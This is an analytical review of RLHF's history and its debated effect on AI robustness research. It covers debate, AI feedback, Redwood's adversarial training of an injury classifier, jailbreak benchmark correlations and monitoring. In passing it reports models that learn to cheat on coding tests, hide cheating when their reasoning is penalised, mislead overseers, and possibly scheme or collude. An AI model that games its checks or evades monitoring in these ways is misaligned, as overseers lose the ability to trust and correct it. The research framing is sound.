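*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI system that does research from sabotaging its company's work. Several parts of the argument are still open research problems. It also assumes that the system is used where some errors are tolerable, so even a successful version would not protect against a single catastrophic action.

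### Models a hundred times too small

Christiano had expected debate and splitting up tasks to give interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than turned out to be necessary. The trials also suggest that size was the obstacle. In the book project, RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was smaller at 6 billion parameters than at 175 billion. Small models could not improve their summaries by revising them, with or without critiques. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues thought models had only recently become large enough to criticise realistic work.

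His schedule was also too optimistic. He had hoped to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification around the end of that year, but later said both estimates were about 2.5 times too short. Counting from mid-2017, that puts the prototype in spring 2021, and the book paper appeared that September.

This weakens the case for starting RLHF as early as 2017. Christiano wanted it early so that work on the harder schemes could begin, but for several years no model was good enough for most of that work. The first tests of amplification and debate did not need RLHF either, because they used an algorithm and an image classifier in place of people. Both points strengthen his concession that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others.

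The early work was still useful once larger models arrived. Wu and colleagues closely followed the training procedure from the 2020 summarisation project, and McAleese and colleagues trained their critic much as OpenAI trained ChatGPT. It had taken about two years to get from the first experiments with language models to reliable summaries. Given these dates, starting in 2018 or 2019 would probably have been early enough for the book project, and starting later would probably have been early enough for the critics.

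### Feedback from AI

Ngo's judgment in *What just happened?* is harsher. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified RLHF as a step towards the next thing in scalable oversight, but Ngo writes that, "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". He argues that Anthropic handed more and more of the checking of AI systems to AI, instead of designing principled ways for people to do it.

His main example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022 to make its models harmless. A language model judges answers against a list of written principles, and the reward model learns from those judgments instead of people's. The policy then trains against the reward model as in ordinary RLHF. According to Liang and colleagues' summary, later research found that AI feedback gives about the same results as human feedback.

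Anthropic's method matched the human feedback baseline without needing a person for every comparison. Christiano and his colleagues had already discussed a similar possibility, that later models would predict people's judgments well enough to make new labels unnecessary.

But cheaper feedback doesn't necessarily improve oversight. If people can't tell which of two plans is better, a model that reproduces their choices will make the same mistakes. Amplification and debate were meant to break a hard judgment down until a person could check part of it reliably. With AI feedback, people write the principles and may never look at an individual judgment.

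In his talk, Leike described an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and used those to train a much larger model. The larger model did noticeably better than the small one on a range of language tasks, but hardly any better at judging which answers people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale to models much more capable than the people judging them, though he pointed out that people differ from small models.

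Ngo is right that amplification and debate have not replaced RLHF as their inventors hoped. He is less convincing about AI-assisted judging in general. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated flawless, and Leike describes AI judges as an ordinary part of training and of monitoring models after release. Ngo also suspects that Anthropic now uses AI help too haphazardly to know whether its current models are deceiving it, but he offers this as an impression, without evidence from inside the company.

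### The return of automated rewards

Meanwhile, AI companies have learned to train models without judges on some tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and the policy learns from the result. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert explains that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when deciding which of two poems is better.

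Programs now produce some of the preference data too. For example, a developer can ask a model to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without it. The lowercase answer is labeled the better response to the full instruction, and a program can easily check that it is lowercase. Lambert reports that in narrow areas like this, automatically generated pairs of answers can work better than pairs chosen for their quality.

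According to Cotra, safety researchers had wanted human feedback to move training away from fully automated rewards, and this reverses that move. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues wrote that most useful tasks had no reward a program could calculate. That is still true of most kinds of work, but mathematics and programming have turned out to be valuable exceptions.

Automated rewards avoid some of RLHF's problems. Flattery doesn't change the result of a test suite, and checking answers takes no human time. But the policy still learns to satisfy the check rather than the intention behind it. The Anthropic model that became broadly misaligned in 2025 had first learned to cheat on programming tasks.

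Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its work harder for people to judge. Leike described an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model this way on school mathematics. As training went on, people became worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. In another version, the model also had to convince a smaller model that its solution was correct, while a rival tried to pass off wrong solutions. People then became faster and more accurate at checking the solutions, although they had only 45 seconds for each. But the model ended up much less capable than it could have been, so this method was not yet competitive.

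The baseline for the harder schemes has therefore changed. A new scheme that beats the plain RLHF of 2022 might offer little to a company that already uses automated checks and AI judges. It would have to prove useful mainly on tasks that no program can check. Ngo expects these tasks to become the next obstacle to more capable AI, which would give companies a commercial reason to improve AI-assisted judging. He also expects these improved methods to be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to oversee much more capable ones reliably.

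## 2018 to 2026: whether RLHF delayed work on robustness

Better judging reduces oversight failures, but it does little about a model that behaves well until a rare input or opportunity appears. Some safety researchers blame RLHF for delaying work on that problem. They argue that it hid signs of the problem, drew people and money away, used up time that slow research needed, or worked so well that AI companies stopped looking for anything better. Whether they are right depends partly on what robustness research was trying to do and how far it got.

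### Three techniques for the worst case

In February 2018, eight months after the first RLHF paper, Christiano described three kinds of technique for preventing catastrophic failures, none of which he was working on himself. He also thought the difficulty of the worst case was one of the most likely reasons aligning prosaic AGI might be impossible.

As in 2017, he mainly wanted to rule out malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. He assumed an overseer much smarter than the model, perhaps thanks to amplification, who would recognise a malign output when they saw it. Researchers would then have to find a model that never produces one.

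The first technique is adversarial training. To provide a guarantee, it would have to find every kind of catastrophic failure. Christiano gave the example of a system in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A developer would find the 20th failure after about 12 days, but a search a thousand times longer, lasting 34 years, would find only ten more. The real world is far more complex than any training process, so a deployed system would eventually fail in ways that the search had missed.

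Verification aims to prove that no input makes the model behave badly. Checking every input is impractical because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 prompts of 100 words, so the proof needs a much shorter argument that covers them all. It also needs a precise definition of bad behaviour, which nobody can write down. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition and verifying a faster model against it. The guarantee would then be only as reliable as the slow model.

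The third technique is interpretability, which means examining a model's internal computations. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve them faithfully in every test, but perhaps only because they believe they will die otherwise, and they would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape. Aliens who could read the humans' minds would notice this motive. He thought malign failures would be easier to find this way than ordinary mistakes, because training develops only the parts of a network that do something during training. Whatever could produce an intelligent malign act should therefore also be active on training data, where researchers can study it.

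Interpretability would have to reveal every such failure in a form that people understand. Using interpretability to correct the model is risky, because repeated training might remove only the failures people can understand. A penalty misapplied to a model's written reasoning had a similar effect in the training run that Google reported in 2026. The model mentioned cheating less often, but its solutions showed more signs of it.

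One reader doubted that any of this could produce a strong argument about the worst case, because verification might require many times more checks than training does, and each check would take a lot of resources. Christiano replied that verification could require few extra resources if the task is hard to learn and the safety property is easy to satisfy.

Developers cannot get the same result by adding a large penalty for catastrophes to RLHF's reward. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that this makes acceptable behaviour part of average performance, so any guarantee holds only on average and stops holding once the inputs differ from those in training.

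### Redwood's injury classifier

Christiano also proposed an adversarial training experiment, which Redwood Research carried out and reported in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Daniel Ziegler had been the first author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on RLHF for language models. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, he explained the project using Christiano's division of alignment into two problems, oversight and catastrophe. The team chose a task that was easy to judge, which left only the problem of catastrophe.

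A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters estimated how likely the new sentence was to introduce a physical injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold, and an injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe.

The team trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote examples that fooled it, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and contractors wrote more with a tool that suggested changes. After each round the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, keeping the total number of examples the same.

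| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure unaided | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test containing 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Quality of the filtered text (50% means as good as unfiltered) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after training, and the text was as good as before. This was partly because the team could reject any sentence with more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious without making the stories noticeably worse. But the classifiers rejected 50 to 60% of the proposed sentences, so the system had to write 2 to 2.5 sentences for each one it kept, which by Leike's way of counting is an alignment tax of 100 to 150% on generating text.

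The random test showed no improvement, but with so few misses it was unlikely to detect one. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340. Ziegler and colleagues noted that their best and worst classifiers differed by a single miss.

The team became more pessimistic a few months later. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says that the project originally aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and that it "fell well short". One researcher took about 40 minutes to write an example in which a character's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass. Redwood also regretted the tone of its first announcement, which had given a misleading impression of success.

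Several things had gone wrong. The team told the contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries, and the training data included few of the worst cases. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set of examples, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks. The classifier was also too small to interpret every story correctly, and even a well-aligned model can make that kind of mistake.

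The failure has so many possible explanations that it is weak evidence against adversarial training. It does show that high reliability is hard to achieve even on a narrow task that any reader can judge. Redwood planned to continue with simpler tasks that a program could check, but seems to have largely dropped this line of work by the spring of 2023.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* still listed adversarial robustness as an open problem. Users could get models to answer questions the models would normally refuse, and developers usually set their defences before release instead of adapting them to attackers. Anthropic's researchers also wrote that they believed AI systems posed no catastrophic risk mainly because the systems lacked the necessary abilities. The researchers did not base this belief on alignment.

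*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (early 2026), an alignment researcher's overview, is more encouraging about the trend. By several measures, models have become better aligned as they have become more capable. But the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes, adversarial robustness is not fully solved, and models are still far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses.

RLHF did not make machine learning systems vulnerable to adversarial attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that all contemporary machine learning systems have this weakness, including game-playing systems like AlphaZero, which are far better than any human and learn by playing against themselves, without human feedback. The criticism of RLHF must therefore be that it slowed the search for a solution.

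### Did RLHF hide the problem?

If RLHF removes the visible faults and leaves the dangerous ones, developers may feel safe too early, and researchers may have trouble convincing anyone that a problem remains.

Christiano found this objection unpersuasive in his 2023 account. He argued that most faults RLHF can fix also have cruder fixes, so without it companies would have hidden the same symptoms in other ways. He thought the objection relied on an "unreasonably optimistic" belief that superficial problems force people to look for deep solutions. Researchers who want to see the faults can still train models without RLHF. They can also train a model with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its overseer.

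Shlegeris conceded more: he expected companies to produce models that only looked aligned, and some researchers and policymakers to be fooled. But he thought a little RLHF would be enough to produce such models, so a boycott by safety researchers would have made hardly any difference.

Their replies work well for deliberate misuse. People began tricking chatbots into breaking their rules as soon as the chatbots were public, which showed early on that RLHF was not robust. The replies are weaker for a model that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to do harm, because such a model shows no symptoms at first and RLHF rewards the appearance of good behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which RLHF on chats left a model misaligned as an agent, supports both sides. A developer who tested only chats would have thought the model was safe, but the researchers found the problem because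 they had a working system to study.

People also disagree about how much of the reassurance RLHF provides is false. After GPT-4's release, one LessWrong commenter wrote that in 2019 they had thought this level of good behaviour might require debate or something similar, and that GPT-4's behaviour was real evidence for simple supervision. Another had expected roughly this result and thought RLHF would fail only in systems that act independently and understand their own situation well, a prediction that a chatbot's good behaviour does little to test.

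### Whether better scores mean more robustness

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide some data on false security in *Safetywashing*. They asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. If a larger model scores better on a safety test just because it is more capable, a company can present that gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title means.

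They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data varies most, to reduce these to a single capability score per model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

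| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Quality of conversation, designed to match human preferences (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Users' votes between two anonymous models (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Fixed questions chosen because they fooled older models (ANLI) | 0.82 |
| Fixed questions with altered wording (AdvGLUE) | 0.66 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
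| Resistance to jailbreaks found by automatic search | −0.28 |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. More capable models did better on the fixed tests of robustness but no better at resisting jailbreaks. They may have done slightly worse, but with only 26 models, correlations of about −0.3 could easily be due to chance. Image classifiers showed the same contrast. Their capability had a correlation of 0.98 with performance on a fixed set of difficult photographs and −0.42 with resistance to attacks computed against each model.

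These results suggest that robustness does not improve automatically with capability, at least against the attacks that matter most, so a delay in robustness research could be harmful. They also give the false-security argument some support, because the preference scores that RLHF aims to raise can go up while resistance to attack stays the same.

But preference scores can rise even without RLHF. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between MT-Bench scores and capability among base models too, and some of the best base models beat many of the chat models. This supports Christiano and Shlegeris, since a company could have pointed to rising "alignment" scores even if nobody had developed RLHF.

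The study compares existing models, so it cannot show how robust they would have been if researchers had spent the RLHF years differently. A flat relationship could mean robustness is neglected or hard. The benchmarks also leave out interpretability and hidden triggers planted in a model, which are closer than jailbreaks to the malign failures Christiano had in mind.

### People and money

RLHF cannot have started the neglect of robustness, because Christiano was already calling reliability neglected in February 2017, before he had any results with human feedback. A year later he wrote that AI safety researchers had historically been "extremely pessimistic about reliability", partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers. FAR.AI instead attributes the neglect to the safety community often assuming that robustness would improve by itself as systems became more capable.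 Either view was a reason to work on something else, with or without RLHF.

Outside that community, robustness was a large field. *AI safety* (2020) counted published papers and found strong growth in work on adversarial robustness, while value alignment, the topic closest to RLHF, was one of the smaller topics. In March 2019, DeepMind (2019) described its work on adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification, while other researchers there were developing RLHF.

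More recent counts also do not show that work on human feedback has displaced work on robustness. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counted the remedies in AI safety papers and found adversarial training 131 times, and reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning a combined 122 times. Another count, of safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences, found 457 on alignment training (a broader category than RLHF), 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults.

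The number of researchers was also growing, so human feedback could attract many people without robustness losing any. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the technical safety workforce grows by 21% a year, doubling in less than four years. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, so most people who could have worked on robustness were working on neither robustness nor human feedback.

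None of these figures measures a counterfactual effect. If robustness papers tripled over some period, they might have quadrupled without RLHF, and the count would look healthy either way. The categories don't match the question very well:

- Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, treat robustness and reward learning as separate areas, but the 2025 workforce analysis puts robustness in a miscellaneous group with scalable oversight.
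- *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches. One of these, "enhancing human feedback", is about cases where people struggle to judge a model's work, so it covers the harder schemes more than plain RLHF.
- Most research on adversarial training for images concerns tiny changes to a picture, as Ziegler and colleagues point out. They allowed any input at all, which is closer to what a guarantee against catastrophe requires.

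The counts also leave out funding. Grant records might show whether funders moved from robustness to RLHF, but only if the records also showed what those funders would otherwise have supported.

Individual careers are more informative, and they provide evidence on both sides. Christiano spent most of 2017 to 2020 on human feedback and language models, although he thought the worst case might make alignment impossible. This is the clearest example of RLHF taking effort away from robustness. But he also co-wrote a 2018 paper on unrestricted adversarial examples and later proposed the Redwood project, which another RLHF researcher led. Shlegeris, who also worked on that project, was not sure in 2022 what better experiments the RLHF researchers could have done at the time. The Redwood team used GPT-3 and a classifier released in late 2021, so nobody could have run their experiment in that form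 in 2018.

RLHF also made some robustness research more urgent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* identifies RLHF and most proposals for scalable oversight as especially sensitive to a lack of robustness. Training acts as an attack on the reward model, so a developer who uses RLHF needs a robust reward model even if no user tries to misuse the product.

### Research that cannot be done in parallel

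Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that total effort is the wrong thing to count. In his invented example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, for instance by 180 people over five years. The other 100 are four strands of 25 years each, in which every step depends on the one before, so adding people doesn't shorten them.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the four strands. Work that brings AGI two years closer leaves all four unfinished, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel research. Soares concludes that most research that advances both alignment and capabilities does more harm than good. He was writing about such work in general, but RLHF is an obvious case.

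The size of the harm depends on how much time was lost. To extend the example, suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 15 and 35 years from now. Lost time changes the outcome only if AGI would otherwise have arrived just after the strands were finished. A loss of two years has a 10% chance of changing the outcome, and a loss of 16 weeks, the top of Habryka's range for ChatGPT, has a chance of about 1.5%. A loss of about four days, which Christiano's guess about his own work implies, has a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Even 1.5% is a lot if the result is a catastrophe, but a benefit of similar size could outweigh it.

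It is also unclear how much robustness research is serial work. Soares thinks work is easier to divide among many people when it is close to observing how current systems behave, and more serial when it needs new concepts. By that rule, adversarial training is mostly parallel. His clearest example of parallel work is using transparency tools to study an AI's thoughts. The serial part would be theory, such as finding a definition of catastrophe precise enough for verification. Researchers could have worked on that throughout the RLHF years, and Christiano returned to theory in 2021.

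One commenter on Soares's post, *A note about differential technological development*, disagrees with him about which period matters most and focuses on the time from when people understand the basic shape of AGI to when strong superintelligence arrives. The commenter thinks each doubling of that period could be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Keeping the systems in use close to what is technically possible might lengthen the period. This reasoning resembles Christiano's overhang argument and depends on the same uncertain assumptions.

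The 25 years also count only human thinking. AI systems that do research could shorten that time, and then more of the alignment work might come late. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* warns against relying on this. It predicts that AI will help, but argues that progress requires many rounds of experiments and that companies will keep using AI in riskier settings in the meantime.

### Good enough to stop looking

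A LessWrong commenter argued against RLHF by quoting Christiano's 2017 warning that it is easy to be too optimistic about methods that don't scale. The commenter thought AI companies were not holding themselves to methods that scale, and that it might have been better if RLHF had failed in some obvious way before AI became dangerous, because companies would then have had to replace it.

Other participants replied that debate and amplification do not scale indefinitely either. One added that it matters a great deal when RLHF fails. If RLHF still works on systems somewhat more capable than people, those systems could help align the next ones, and a method that lasts that long may be enough.

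Anthropic's research recommendations offer some evidence for the complaint that RLHF delayed work on robustness. They describe the company's alignment measurements as focused on "relatively surface-level properties", which are enough for current chatbots but not for future systems in high-stakes settings. A company has less reason to fund deeper tests when its product already passes the ones it needs to pass. But a worse product would not necessarily have led to deeper tests. For example, Microsoft first responded to Sydney's failures by limiting the length of conversations.

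Christiano and Shlegeris both saw RLHF as something to extend. In 2023 Christiano listed work on robustness among the extensions he was most excited about, especially for cases where developers cannot train on the situations a system will face, or where the acceptable failure rate is tiny compared with the amount of training data. Shlegeris described the best current plan as training on feedback from people with AI assistance, using some inputs that a red team has chosen to make the model behave very badly. Adversarial training of this kind needs people or models to judge the behaviour it uncovers, and RLHF provides a way to train on those judgments. Buhl suggests that using debate in high-stakes settings might also require ways to find the contexts in which a model behaves badly.

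Companies have gone beyond plain RLHF. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, models have arguably passed the level at which people can supervise them reliably, yet alignment has continued to improve instead of levelling off "as RLHF runs out of steam". One reason is that developers have not seen much scheming or collusion, so they can use models to monitor other models. Models already understand their situation well enough that, if they began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard.
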